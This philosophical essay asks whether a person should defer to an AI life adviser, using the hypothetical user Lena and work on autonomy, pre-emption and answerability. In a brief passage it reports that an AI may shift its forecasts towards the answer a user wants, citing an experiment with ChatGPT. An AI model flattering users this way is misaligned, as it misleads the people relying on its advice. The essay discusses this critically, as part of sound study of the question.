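Another objection is that pre-emption can keep people deferring to a bad authority they have learned to trust. A human expert may show that he is unreliable by hesitating, contradicting himself or breaking professional standards. Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs and can also shape what their users see, which makes problems harder for users to notice. He overstates the first point, since an AI can contradict itself too, and Lena's could tell her when it is unsure. But his worry that an AI's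 authority can reinforce itself does apply to an adviser that talks with her every day and influences what she reads and tries.

The remaining objection is that pre-emption makes people give up their own grounds for a belief. A human expert usually reasons in ways that other people can partly reconstruct, but many AI systems give only an answer. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most may be right without understanding why. The objection is weaker in Lena's case because her AI explains itself when she asks, although the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the forecast.

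Lange proposes a total evidence view instead. A person should add the AI's output to her own reasons and normally give it a lot of weight. She should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has shown that it is reliable. For Lena's AI, whether boats are worth years of her life is such a question.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same kind of mistake. It might regularly overrate pursuits in which she makes quick progress.
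- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
- She has independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider, such as the pain in her wrists.

If none of these conditions applies, she defers. Lange admits that few current AI systems would easily meet his requirements for authority, though he thinks some medical imaging systems come close. He claims that his view gives people a reason to oversee AI even apart from moral concerns, because somebody has to notice when one of the four conditions applies. He also expects it to stop experts from losing their skills, since they have to stay alert for exceptions. That is less convincing, because checking for exceptions would give Lena practice at finding gaps in the AI's forecasts but little practice at making her own.

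### How a pre-emptionist can reply

A pre-emptionist can accept most of Lange's procedure. Lange says that the AI's output should supplement Lena's reasons, not replace them, but he tells her to defer whenever none of the four conditions applies. In those cases her own reasons do not affect what she concludes.

Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically also has good reason to think that the authority has evaluated her own evidence better than she did. She should then stop relying on that evidence directly. The AI knows that Lena is bored with dinghies because she told it. If it still predicts that she will hate the larger boat, she would be counting her boredom twice if she used it to oppose the forecast. This argument does not apply to her wrists, which the AI has not heard about, so a pre-emptionist can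 also let her override the AI because of them.

*Preemptive Authority* defends a similar limit for expert judgments that sound outrageous. Some of these judgments are true, so sounding outrageous isn't by itself a reason to reject one. A layperson can still reject some of them, for instance because other experts disagree. If the AI tells Lena that she would be happiest as a tax inspector, her astonishment doesn't show that the AI is wrong, but she could ask whether another good adviser agrees.

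The two sides still disagree about reasons the AI has already considered, and Lena could partly test who is right. If the AI has made full use of everything she knows, her opinion adds nothing to its forecast, which should be right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees. If their errors are independent, the AI's forecast should be right 95% of the time when she agrees and 79% when she disagrees. A few years of written forecasts might show which pattern is closer to the truth. If it is the second, Lena should still give her own opinion some weight, even when she cannot say what the AI has missed.

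Quigley raises a problem about how Lena could recognise the exceptions. In his example, a government reasonably restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. Someone who is not an expert on epidemics has a loved one a few streets away, just across a district boundary, who is ill and cannot get proper care. He knows something about this case that a general rule could not allow for, which Quigley calls accidental expertise. Nobody can list such cases in advance. To find out whether his case is an exception, he has to think about whether the rule is worth obeying here, which a pre-emptive rule is supposed to spare him from doing.

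Quigley therefore recommends a habit of obedience instead of pre-emption. A person with this habit normally obeys without deliberating, but certain cues, which he calls "red lights" after the philosopher Philip Pettit, make her stop and think. She will make some mistakes that reflection would have prevented, but she will save time and can avoid some of her own biases.

This seems a sensible way for Lena to treat forecasts if the cues work, but they may not work well after six years of good advice. The participants studied by Landes and colleagues reacted against obvious nonsense but paid little attention to an adviser's poor record.

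Lena could also tell the AI about her wrists. Lange suggests asking for an updated assessment in such cases, and if the AI uses the new information well, Lena no longer needs to override it. But the AI may shift its forecast towards the answer she wants, much as ChatGPT moved towards its users' plans in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, so she would learn more by mentioning her wrists without revealing which answer that is.

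### Which matters are hers to decide?

Even if Lena believes every forecast, she still has to choose what to do. Raz's independence condition exempts some choices from any authority, but it does not list them. Adams thinks a person should be able to decide which of her reasons take priority in matters such as friends, family life and choice of profession. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, likewise sees value in being the author of one's career and relationships rather than blindly following authority or drifting. These examples are plausible, but we need to know what they have in common before we can tell whether Lena's choice of boats belongs with them.

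They might have in common that there is no independent fact about which aim is right. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* describes Raz's view that people can flourish in many different lives, which realise values we cannot rank against each other. A life of contemplation and a life of action can both be good without either being better. If this is true of boatbuilding and playing the cello, the AI cannot be more reliable than Lena about which is better, because there is no fact about which is better.

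This explains why she need not defer, but not why she should choose for herself. If neither life is better, she could toss a coin or let the AI pick. The AI can also still be right that a pursuit would be bad for her, or about which of two good ones she would give up by spring.

Enoch offers a reason for her to choose for herself. He assumes, as many philosophers do, that other things being equal, a life is better for being shaped by the person's own values and choices. Within autonomy, he distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final word, from non-alienation, which is living in accord with one's deep commitments. In his example, he is committed to a diet but about to give in to a dessert when his son takes it away. His life now accords better with his commitments, but he no longer has the final word on whether to eat the dessert.

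Some influences leave both values in place and still seem to reduce autonomy. Suppose a cafeteria puts the salads at eye level because people tend to choose what they see first. A diner who wants to eat well takes a salad, though he could easily have taken the fries. He had the final word, and he ate in line with his commitments. Enoch thinks something is missing because the nudge breaks the proper connection between these two values. He compares this to knowledge, which on some theories requires a justified true belief and the right connection between the justification and the truth.

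If Enoch is right, Lena's own choosing must help explain why her life suits her. It is not enough that boats suit her and that she could say no. She can still take advice. Enoch thinks someone can choose a retirement plan autonomously by consulting experts and then deciding for herself, partly on their advice. Lena does something similar if she lets the AI settle what to believe about next spring and then decides for herself whether to start another boat. But if she approves its proposals without considering them, her life suits her mainly because the AI chose well.

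Getting things right sometimes matters more than deciding for oneself. Lena gives up very little authorship by following the AI's advice about which glue to use. If it warns her that the solvents in her workshop are damaging her lungs, her safety matters more than working this out herself. The case for deciding herself is strongest for large choices that shape her life and have several good answers. If neither boatbuilding nor the cello is better, she loses no accuracy by choosing between them herself, so even a modest value in choosing justifies it. This supports treating the choice to build boats as hers, but not ignoring the AI's forecasts about it.

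Relationships give Lena a different reason not to let the AI's word replace her own reasons. Suppose she sits up all night with a grieving friend because the AI told her to, and she treats its word as settling the matter. On Zagzebski's account, she would have had just as good a reason to stay at home if the AI had told her to do that. Her friend has cause to be hurt if he learns this, even though she did the right thing, because he wanted her to be there because she cared about him. When an authority's word replaces that concern, it changes what she gives him.

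Lena can still take plenty of advice about her friend. The AI might tell her that he is likely to feel worst on Sunday evening, or that people in mourning often want company more than conversation. She then has to work out for herself how to respond. She also need not have chosen the friend without help. People in arranged marriages can come to love a spouse their parents chose, so how two people treat each other may matter more than who introduced them. This reason applies to much of friendship and family life, but to boatbuilding only where Lena's work affects people she is close to.

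### Forecasts that help to come true

The case for deferring to the AI relies on its 90% record, but some of its forecasts may be right because Lena heard them. If the AI tells her she will love boatbuilding, she may take it up with more enthusiasm and stay through the dull first months. After a year she has skills and a half-finished hull, which give her new reasons to go on. If it tells her she would tire of the cello, she may never start. A year later she does not value playing it, so the forecast counts as correct, although nobody has found out whether she would have loved it.

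Suppose the AI would have been right about only 80 of the hundred questions if it hadn't shared its forecasts, and that sharing them made ten of the wrong ones come true. An AI with 80% accuracy and errors independent of Lena's would disagree with her on 38 questions and be right on 24 of them, or 63%. It would still be right more often than Lena when they disagreed, but by much less than at 79%. She would also need less information that the AI lacks before it became reasonable to override it.

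A forecast that helps bring about what it predicts need not harm Lena. A teacher who is sure that a pupil will come to love the cello may give him the confidence to keep practising until he does. Lena's pleasure in boats is just as real if the AI's encouragement helped to produce it. But such successes are poor evidence of the AI's insight. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority's legitimacy depends on whether it helps people comply with reasons they have apart from its directives. If boats suit Lena partly because the AI persuaded her to spend years on them, that part of its success does not show that it understood what she already had reason to do.

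Quigley makes a comparable point about governments. A tyrant can get everyone to coordinate by threatening harsh punishment, but this does not give him legitimate authority. Lena's AI threatens nobody, but its ability to make its predictions come true also does not mean it knows what would be good for her.

She could measure some of this influence. For a random half of the pursuits she is considering, the AI could seal its forecasts for a year and neither encourage nor discourage her. If its forecasts were right for 90% of the pursuits it discussed with her and only 80% of the others, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much its advice had raised its accuracy. She would also have to try a few of the pursuits it expected her to dislike, perhaps starting with the cello.

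## Can she freely choose a life of following advice?

Suppose Lena gets tired of writing down forecasts and weighing reasons. After thinking about it for a month, she decides to do whatever the AI suggests from now on, from what to cook to whether to build another boat. Nobody has pushed her into this, and she expects to enjoy it.

Her decision may be autonomous even if the life she leads afterwards is not. Garnett gives the example of a woman who has always dreamt of serving her country in the military. She freely enlists during a war and goes to a combat zone, where she has to follow orders and cannot leave because the army shoots deserters. In terms Garnett borrows from the philosopher Clare Chambers, the soldier has second-order autonomy because she freely chose a life under orders, but she lacks first-order autonomy because other people direct what she does in it.

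Garnett thinks the same is true of the Deferential Wife, who lives to serve her husband. No threat forces her to defer, so he has to explain how deference can still reduce her autonomy.

### Doing what someone wants because he wants it

Garnett says that a person is disposed to practical deference if she treats the fact that someone wants something as an especially weighty reason, in itself, to bring it about, whatever it is. When the wife draws up a guest list, she invites certain people because her husband wants them there, not because he has helped her see that they would be good company. If he had wanted other guests, she would have had an equally strong reason to invite those.

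Someone who hands over her money at gunpoint has the same kind of reason. If the robber had told her to stand on one leg instead, she would have had just as strong a reason to do that. But the robber creates her reason with a threat, while the wife gives weight to her husband's wishes without being threatened. Garnett therefore describes internalised deference as the internal side of coercion without the external side. He suggests this may be why people so often keep deferring after the coercion has stopped.

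He calls deference a form of rule because of this similarity. Part of ruling oneself is not being under someone else's rule, and the wife puts herself under her husband's will. The argument does not depend on finding her authentic self, because her husband rules her even if her deference expresses her deepest values.

If the argument applied to everyone who cares about someone else, only loveless people could be autonomous. Garnett avoids this conclusion by distinguishing a person's desires from their interests. He imagines a woman who finds her elderly father difficult but lets him move in with her. She is obeying him if she does this simply because he wants to, but acting out of love if she does it because she thinks it would be best for him. If he would be better off in a care home, a daughter acting from love would refuse, while an obedient one would take him in anyway. Love still gives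 some weight to desires, because getting what one wants is usually part of doing well. For example, a parent may let a toddler wear her red shoes because it is good for the child to have some say in what she wears.

A harder case is the Doting Wife, who puts her husband's interests far above her own but defies him for his own good, for instance by refusing to help him smoke. Her life can seem as troubling as the Deferential Wife's, but Garnett thinks this is because her situation is unjust, not because she lacks autonomy. If her husband doted on her in return, or if she were devoted to a baby, few people would worry about her, though her attitude would be the same. As things are, both spouses look after his interests and neither looks after hers. This explanation is convincing as long as she has aims of her own to set aside. A wife who dotes for forty years may never form any, whereas most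 parents of babies had other aims before and return to them later.

### Who writes the life?

One could accept all this and say that second-order autonomy is enough, since the wife is living as she wants to. Garnett replies with the case of a young man who has long dreamt of being an architect. His father tells him to take over the family farm, and he complies because he believes children should defer to their parents. He never decides that this was a mistake, but he often thinks about the life he would have had.

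The young man has more control over his life than if his father had forced him onto the farm at gunpoint, but less than someone who chose farming for its own sake. Garnett compares him to a novelist who decides to use another person's plot. The decision is hers, but she is less fully the author of the book than if she had devised the plot. Similarly, the young man's life is partly ghost-written. Garnett concludes that a fully self-authored life requires autonomy at both levels, so a person loses something by deferring even if she freely chose to defer.

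The comparison depends on what an author does. Westlund argues in *Authors, narrators, and autonomous agents* that interpreting our lives as narratives is how we construct ourselves as authors and take responsibility for what we construct. This seems to leave the young man more to do than Garnett allows. Although his father chose the farm, he can work out what the farm and his loyalty mean to him and take responsibility for that.

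But someone else can also supply the interpretation. Nellie Wieland, in *The Abnegated Self*, discusses people who have handed over their agency so completely that the reasons and stories they give are really another person's. She lists four features of a strong self:

- It fits together with the person's reasons and desires.
- It continues over time.
- The person endorses it on reflection.
- Other people engage with it or recognise it.

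A woman who believes and wants whatever her guru does could appear to have all four features, because she could copy a coherent set of desires, a life story and even her reasons for endorsing them. Wieland therefore adds that the features must come from the person's own perspective. This is plausible, but it leaves open how to recognise a perspective as someone's own, which was the original difficulty.

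Wieland shows that self-abnegation does not require an oppressor. Some people never develop much of a self because their society treats them as unfit to decide anything or because one person dominates them, but others give up their selves willingly. Wieland describes a worker who renounces his desires so that nothing at an overbearing workplace can threaten them, and believers who regard themselves as vehicles of God's will. Lena's plan resembles these willing cases more than brainwashing.

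### An adviser that never gives orders

Garnett's argument does not apply to everyone who follows advice. In one of his examples, a doctor recommends medicine X, but her patient then sees an email in which she admits that she has a grudge against him, wants him to take X because it will harm him, and thinks medicine Y would be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take Y, because her wishes mattered to him only as a sign of her judgment about his health.

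Lena could have any of three reasons for following the AI's advice to start another boat, and she would react differently to new information depending on which reason she had.

| Why she follows the advice | The AI's reasons turn out to be bad | Its record turns out to be poor | It says it wants her to build boats but judges that the cello would suit her better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reasons persuade her | She reconsiders | She carries on | She asks what the reasons for the cello are |
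| It is usually right | She carries on if its record is still good | She reconsiders | She takes up the cello |
| It wants her to | She carries on | She carries on | She builds the boat |

Only the last row describes practical deference. Lena has followed the AI mostly because it is usually right, so Garnett's argument does not show that the AI rules her. He claims only that practical deference is enough to reduce autonomy. He allows that relying on another's judgment could also reduce autonomy, but leaves the question of when to a theory of testimony.

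Lena might be wrong about which row she is in. Garnett points out that people can hide their deference, even from themselves, by citing other reasons, sometimes ones supplied by the person they defer to. He suspects deference when someone always finds reasons for whatever the other person wants and does not respond much to criticism of those reasons. Lena will always have a reason to cite, because the AI gives her one whenever she asks.

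An observer can also make the opposite mistake, seeing deference in someone who is following her own preferences. Garnett imagines a woman who has always wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and a conservative marriage, and who picks a husband who wants his wife to live that way. She seems to obey him, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. Lena would be like this woman if she would switch to a different AI as soon as hers stopped recommending boats.

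Lena can be ruled by the AI's will only if the AI has one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents (AI systems built around a language model) can have both. On one family of theories, wanting something means having the right dispositions, such as dispositions to behave in certain ways. If Lena's AI steadily steered her towards boats across many conversations, it might count as wanting her to build them. Some versions also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, which would be harder to establish.

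But ghost-writing may not require a will. Suppose a man devotes his life to obeying a god who doesn't exist. Nobody rules him, yet he seems no more the author of his life than he would be if the god were real. Or suppose Garnett's novelist took her plot from a machine that combines events at random. She would have devised no more of the plot than if a friend had written it. If so, Garnett's argument about rule applies to Lena only if she follows another's wishes, but his argument about authorship could apply even if the AI has no wishes.

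The argument about authorship needs a limit, or it would count all advice as ghost-writing. A novelist who cuts a scene because her editor has shown her that it drags is still the author of the book, because she understands for herself why the cut works. Likewise, Lena does not lose authorship when the AI's reasons persuade her. She gives up little authorship by trusting its record on glue, which is not part of her life's story, but she gives up more if she lets its record decide how she spends the next three years.

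Some AI models are reluctant to make such large decisions for people. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support human agency, includes a test in which users ask a model to make an important life decision and say they will act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently declined, so the researchers made the test harder by adding arguments for deciding, such as the user's stress. Sharma and colleagues list other ways an AI can return a decision to the user, such as asking what matters most to them or recommending someone who knows the subject.

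Garnett's view implies that if Lena wants to obey the AI, she falls short of self-authorship even when it declines to decide for her. Someone who wants to live under another's will either has her life directed by another or has to direct it herself when she doesn't want to. Garnett calls deference "counter-autonomous" for this reason. His argument is weaker in the second case, because wants change. After a month of having to choose for herself, Lena might remember that she likes choosing.

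### Sharing authority or surrendering it

Westlund gives a more favourable account of letting others direct us. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* (2018), she argues that autonomy, in one sense, requires sovereign authority over one's choices and actions, and that a person must be able to share this authority. People share it by using normative powers, which are powers to change what people owe one another, such as the power to promise. If Lena promises to help a friend launch his boat on Saturday, he gains a claim on her time that day. Lena has used her authority over her time, and she would have less authority if she could not make such promises.

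Normative powers also depend on other people. Westlund holds that a person has them only if others recognise her as having the same basic authority to use them as everyone else. If a woman refuses to lend her brother money and her family treats the refusal as sulking, her refusal does not have its proper effect. Westlund argues that such failures compromise autonomy.

Garnett's and Westlund's views differ about a crew that makes one of its members captain. On Garnett's definition, sailors who treat the captain's wishes as weighty reasons, whatever those wishes are, give up some first-order autonomy. On Westlund's view, they can be sharing authority that remains theirs, provided they and the captain recognise each other as equals. Both descriptions can be true, since the captain decides when to reef the sails but her right to decide comes only from the crew.

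We can compare Lena's arrangement with the crew's on three points. The sailors can leave at the next port, and Lena can stop following the advice at any time. But if she is badly out of practice at deciding, she may go back to it within days.

The captain's authority covers only the voyage, not whom the sailors marry. Lena has set no limit on the AI's authority. If she plans to follow its advice on everything, that includes its advice on whether to continue the plan. She would then have given up the one decision that made the arrangement hers, so she should at least keep that decision for herself.

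Recognition is the hardest condition to meet. In *Deciding Together* (2009), Westlund says that people who deliberate jointly accept reasons that apply to them as a pair, guided by a special concern for mutuality. A couple deciding where to live can do this because each has a life that the decision will affect. Lena's AI can take her refusals seriously and argue with her respectfully, but it has no life of its own to spend on boats. She also doesn't seem to owe it anything. If she ignores its advice, she breaks no promise and it has no right to complain, unless AI systems turn out to have a moral standing that few people now grant them.

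So Lena is not sharing authority in Westlund's sense, but she has not surrendered it either, because the AI has not gained a right to her obedience. She is more like a dieter who decides to follow a printed meal plan and can tear it up without wronging anyone. She would surrender her authority if she also let the AI decide whether the arrangement should continue, or if she lost the ability to make any other plan for herself.

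### Reasons to do one's own homework

Even if she keeps the power to stop, Lena may have reasons not to follow advice indefinitely. Knutzen (2021), in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, looks for such reasons in morality, where many people find it odd to adopt a view just because someone else holds it. He argues that there are standing reasons against moral deference, but that other reasons can easily outweigh them. On this view, someone deciding whether to withdraw life support from a person in a coma should defer to a friend who is better placed to judge.

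Knutzen appeals to four values. First, people should be able to justify their conduct to one another with reasons they actually hold. Second, moral norms often need correction, and a society in which many people think independently is more likely to correct them and less likely to spread one person's mistake. Third, people should understand the norms that bind them. Knutzen imagines an institution that requires everyone to hop on one foot at bus stops and ostracizes offenders. Its members would live under onerous rules without knowing why. Morality need not be like that, because people can grasp the reasons for its rules. Fourth, people who copy their moral views from others can explain less and handle new cases less well.

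None of this rules out asking for an answer. A student who copies an answer can still go back and work out why it is right. Knutzen objects mainly to people who defer and never work out the reasons.

He hypothesizes that similar explanations apply to other questions, including whether to marry and what to do with a free afternoon. His values apply to Lena's life to different degrees. Understanding binding norms matters less, since nobody will blame her for not building boats. Independent thinking matters if millions of people follow the same adviser, because they might all try the same few ways of living, but Lena's contribution to that problem is tiny. The point about new cases applies to her directly. If she has enjoyed ten pursuits on the AI's recommendation without asking what they had in common, she will not know how to look for an eleventh.

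### What autonomy is worth

These are reasons to value deciding for oneself, but they do not show that it matters more than everything else. Garnett says only that deference makes a person worse off in one respect. Some deferential lives may be much better on the whole than some independent ones. Wieland admits that her view of self-abnegation as a terrible loss may be a personal bias, since people who give up their own goals can still be happy, and pursuing one's own goals can be lonely and disappointing.

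Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* presents a stronger version of this reply. On this version, preferring autonomy to better results is a bias, because people's choices show that they care more about good outcomes than about being free to choose them. The essay rejects this argument because it holds that a good life is a continuing practice of self-authorship, not a set of outcomes. But a good life can be both, since Lena's health and friendships matter to her whoever arranged them, and having arranged them herself may matter too. If both matter, she has to ask how much of one she would give up for the other.

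*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people could become "happy slaves" to a vastly more intelligent AI that relieved them of tiring decisions about dinner, dating, work and voting, and that their lives would then lose any coherent meaning. That seems exaggerated, since soldiers and nuns must obey their superiors and don't find their lives meaningless. But Lena should not give up decisions like voting for her own comfort, because the result affects other people.

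A choice to defer can still deserve respect. Garnett thinks the Deferential Wife's choice of marriage may call for the same respect as other autonomous choices. But respecting that choice does not settle every later decision. If researchers invited her to join a complex medical study and she answered "ask my husband", they would have to wonder whether she could validly consent. A surgeon would have the same worry if Lena answered "ask my AI".

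The trade is easiest to defend when it is temporary. Suppose Lena's sister dies and Lena lets the AI plan her days for three months because she cannot face planning them. She gets rest she badly needs, she knows what she is giving up, and she will soon take it back. In a permanent arrangement she gives up more, and the loss is harder to foresee. Garnett grants the wife second-order autonomy because she could still set her husband's wishes aside and act on her other reasons. If Lena gradually loses the ability to set the AI's advice aside in the same way, her original decision will not make the later years autonomous, however carefully she made it. She would do better to let the arrangement lapse every year and run her own life for a few weeks before deciding whether to renew it.

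## Can she answer for aims that came from a better reasoner?

However long Lena follows the AI's advice, people will sometimes ask her why she lives as she does. Andrea Westlund thinks a person's autonomy depends on whether she holds herself answerable when others question or criticize the commitments that guide what she does. Westlund developed this idea in her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), in a 2003 paper with the same main title, and in "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009). Lena may find it hard to hold herself answerable in this way, because many of her best reasons came from the AI, which argues better than she does.

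### In the grip of a commitment

Westlund wants to distinguish people who govern their commitments from people who are in the grip of them. In a 2011 symposium on Westlund's work, Stoljar illustrates the distinction with a woman who adopts an exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. On Michael Bratman's theory, the regime speaks for her because policies like it hold a person's life together over time. Westlund thinks it is more natural to tell her that the depression is speaking. Her depression keeps her from taking seriously any reason against the regime.

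The Deferential Wife is in a similar position. Westlund imagines a friend asking her why she has agreed to move for her husband's job when it will disrupt her own life. Lee (2022) recounts in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* that the wife "casts about for things to say" and finally says she just wants him to have what he wants. Westlund calls this deep deference, because the wife has no basis for deferring that isn't itself deferential. She contrasts the wife with an Anti-Feminist, who also thinks husbands should make all the decisions, but has a justification ready and will argue about it. Westlund counts the Anti-Feminist as autonomous, someone one can disagree with and even engage as a political opponent.

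Lee asks whether the two women are really so different. If the Anti-Feminist defers to her husband only because the Bible tells her to, she may just be deferring to the Bible. Westlund's answer depends on how she responds to further questions. If a friend asks why she trusts that reading of the Bible, an answerable woman will treat this as another question for her to answer.

Answerability takes more than the ability to answer. *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (Jackson 2018) quotes a passage from Westlund's 2003 paper about people who have this ability but do not hold themselves answerable. One would use it only if she had something to gain, another does not see that she owes anyone an answer, and a third fully understands when other people owe answers but never feels the demand in her own case. Westlund therefore calls answerability a normative competence in *Reply to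 Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011). An answerable person expects herself to respond to legitimate questions and feels that she owes a suitable response.

This makes autonomy relational in an unusual way. Answerability is a fact about a person's own mind, but describing it requires mentioning other people, because an answerable person sees herself as one responsible person among many. She could be answerable even while living alone, since her critics may be imaginary. The account is neutral about the content of a person's aims, so two people with the same aim can differ in autonomy. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who accept the same subordinate place in their families, but only one of them is prepared to take up other people's criticisms and respond to them. On Westlund's account, only that woman is autonomous, even if the criticisms never convince her.

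Stoljar points out that both women regard their religion as essential to who they are, so the first woman's commitment cannot be more authentic than the second's. Westlund agrees, and concludes that a commitment can be authentic without being autonomous. Boatbuilding could therefore express Lena's deepest sense of herself without her being autonomous in pursuing it.

An answerable person also does not have to win arguments. Westlund says that holding oneself answerable involves humility, or being open to finding that one cannot ultimately defend some of one's commitments. Rocha, another contributor to the symposium, describes Clayton Bigsby, a Dave Chappelle character who is blind, Black and a white supremacist, and does not know that he is Black. Bigsby has written many books defending white supremacy, so Rocha thinks Westlund must count him as autonomous, even after he learns that he is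 Black. Westlund draws on her point about humility to reply that Bigsby is in the grip of his values because he cannot consider that they might be mistaken.

### Who is entitled to an answer?

People do not owe everyone an explanation. The hardest case for Westlund is Betty, a hospital patient described by the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg. Betty refused a skin graft that might have saved her life, and seemed to think her doctors were unreasonable to ask why. Westlund concludes that Betty was in the grip of the value of independence and her opposition to authority. Schellenberg worries that socially vulnerable people are more likely than others to feel threatened by demands for justification.

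As Lee explains, Westlund responds by limiting who may ask and what counts as a response. The critic must have a relationship with the person questioned that makes sense of the question, such as being her neighbour or a fellow member of the moral community. It must be clear why the matter concerns the critic, and reasonable to expect the other person to share that concern. The critic must also accept responses other than arguments. Someone can show that she takes a criticism seriously by saying she will think about it, or by trying to repair the relationship it concerns.

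These limits make the condition less severe, but they don't fully settle Betty's case. Her doctors had an obvious reason to ask, but she may have thought about the surgery for weeks and preferred not to discuss it with them. If so, she could have been answerable without showing it. Lena can ignore a stranger at a bus stop who demands that she defend boatbuilding, but her sister, who has hardly seen her since Lena took it up, can fairly expect some response.

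### Three answers to her sister

Suppose the sister asks why Lena builds boats, and Lena says that the adviser recommended it. This sounds like deep deference, but the sister can't tell until she asks why Lena follows the adviser's recommendations. Jackson distinguishes deep deference from prudential deference, which includes the case of someone who always defers to her mother because she thinks her mother is wise and loves her. If Lena says that the AI has usually been right about her and that she doesn't want to waste another year on something she will drop, she is answering for her policy of following its advice. If she can say only that the AI thinks she should follow it, she has not answered for that policy.

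Even in the better case, Lena has only partly answered her sister. If her sister objects that Lena never sails the boats she builds, Lena can only cite the AI's record, so they cannot discuss what is good or bad about building boats. On Westlund's account, Lena may be autonomous in relying on the AI, but she has not yet shown that her commitment to boats is autonomous.

In the second version, Lena recites reasons the AI gave her: the work absorbs her, she can see her progress, and a well-made boat lasts for decades. Her sister says it can't matter much to Lena that the boats last, since she gives each one away within a month and never asks what became of it. Nobody has raised this with Lena before, and she has no reply.

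Her autonomy depends on what she does with the objection, not on whether she can rebut it. If she repeats her three reasons as if her sister had not spoken, that suggests she is in the grip of her aim. If she admits that she had never thought of the objection, and is still thinking about it at the bench the next morning, that shows she holds herself answerable for her aim. So two people who fit the second version can borrow exactly the same reasons, and one can pass while the other fails.

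Lena could also ask the AI how to respond. There is nothing wrong with this if she then considers whether its reply is true of her. But she might just pass her sister's objection to the AI and its reply back to her sister. She would then fit Westlund's description of a deeply deferential person, who hears every challenge "as addressed through her to someone else". It would not help that the AI's reasons fit her desires since, as Wieland recognises, a person can take a coherent set of reasons and desires from someone else.

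In the third version, Lena can revise and defend the reasons herself. She concedes that she doesn't care how long the boats last, drops that reason, and says that what she loves is bending a plank into a curve it resists. When her sister asks whether making chairs would be as satisfying, she says she tried it and missed the curves. This Lena passes because she can now review her reasons herself, even though the AI may have supplied the first ones. But she would fail if she could rebut every objection and never considered that she might be wrong, since Bigsby could do that too.

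Jackson thinks a person must see the alternatives as really open to her, which is more basic than being willing to answer for her aims. Lena might discuss boats intelligently for hours and never feel that she could stop building them. That would be worth knowing, but Jackson's condition seems too strict to apply generally. Jackson takes from the psychiatrist Allen Wheelis the example of a kind man who never considers becoming a sadist. If autonomy required him to see sadism as an option, he would not be autonomous in one of his firmest and best commitments. Westlund would ask only whether he holds himself answerable for his kindness, and she thinks most of us have deeply held values that nobody has ever questioned.

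### Could her sister tell the difference?

After one conversation, Lena's sister might well be unable to tell whether Lena can defend her reasons herself or has only rehearsed her answers. Suppose the AI has taken Lena through the usual objections and given her replies to nine in ten of the questions people ask. If the questions are independent, there is a 73% chance that she has rehearsed replies to all of the first three, and a 35% chance that she has rehearsed replies to all of the first ten. If Lena can consult the AI during the conversation, even a hundred questions might not be enough to show whether she can defend her reasons herself.

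Her sister would learn more by asking about something the AI has not heard about, such as a childhood summer when Lena left a treehouse half built. She could also come back a month later to see whether the objection made any difference. Lena might have kept the latest boat, or written to the person who has the first one. She might also have done nothing and be able to explain why. These signs are not conclusive either, because the AI might have suggested them.

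A questioner can make the opposite mistake with someone who is slow to find words. Lee discusses this problem when asking how people should decide who counts as autonomous. In one of Lee's examples, Jane is happy to be a housewife, and a theorist concludes that she isn't autonomous because she hasn't rejected sexist norms. Jane protests that she knows what she wants. Lee thinks that settling the matter without consulting her would be disrespectful, and also bad inquiry, because an outsider can easily be wrong about why she lives as she does.

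Women who campaign against abortion have often thought their position through, though an outsider might assume that they passively absorbed traditional ideas about motherhood. Faye Ginsburg, whose work Lee discusses, found that they often described overcoming an early ambivalence about pregnancy, or even a resistance to it. Some had first identified with liberal feminism and had to criticise that commitment to reach their present one.

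Lee recommends dialogue as a way to find out whether people are autonomous, but does not accept Westlund's view that autonomy consists in answerability. Lee cautions that demands for reasons favour articulate people, and that a person's fluent reasons may hide the effects of an oppressive upbringing. An AI makes both problems worse. It can make Lena sound thoughtful about an aim she has never examined, and people used to such polished answers may take an honest "I'm not sure" to mean that she has not thought at all.

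Lena's sister should therefore give her the benefit of the doubt. Lee thinks anyone who denies that a person is autonomous carries a heavy burden of proof. Rocha adds that we can base respect on a person's capability for autonomy, whether or not she has achieved it. On his view, even if the sister decided that Lena's choice of the boats was not autonomous, she should try to persuade her rather than manipulate or coerce her.

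### When the adviser asks the questions

The AI could also be the one to ask Lena for her reasons. Christman considered something similar in his contribution to the symposium, where he posed a dilemma for Westlund. Suppose people should be ready to answer for their values because this gives those values a better foundation. Then a person could do just as well "by answering to a machine" cleverly programmed to ask the right questions, and her relationships with other people would matter only as a means. But if Westlund says people must answer to one another for some other reason, she seems to rely on an ideal of how they should relate that reasonable people disagree about.

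Westlund replies that answerability is more than skill at sorting through reasons. The deeply deferential person may have that skill, but she does not hold herself to any expectation that she use it. The expectation is relational because one person can hold another to it, or hold herself to it when she is sensitive to what others may ask. Westlund adds that the expectation does not come from a vision of the good life, since on her view it is part of how self-government works. This answers Christman if Westlund is right about self-government. His machine could still help Lena examine her reasons, even if it could not make her feel that she owed anyone an answer.

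The AI has advantages over Lena's sister for that job. It remembers what Lena said in the first year, it has plenty of time, and it can raise objections that her friends are too polite to mention. But suppose it can defeat any defence she offers and also argue convincingly for any aim she might have. On Monday it persuades her that boatbuilding is a way of avoiding people, and on Tuesday, at her request, it defends boatbuilding so well that she is ashamed of having doubted it.

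If the AI would certainly win the argument whether her aim was good or bad, her defeat is no evidence of which it is. If she was 80% confident before the argument that boats were right for her, she should be just as confident afterwards. The defence it constructs on Tuesday is no evidence either, since it could have defended the cello equally well. The argument would be informative only if the AI were more likely to win against bad aims than good ones, for example because it raised only objections it judged to be sound.

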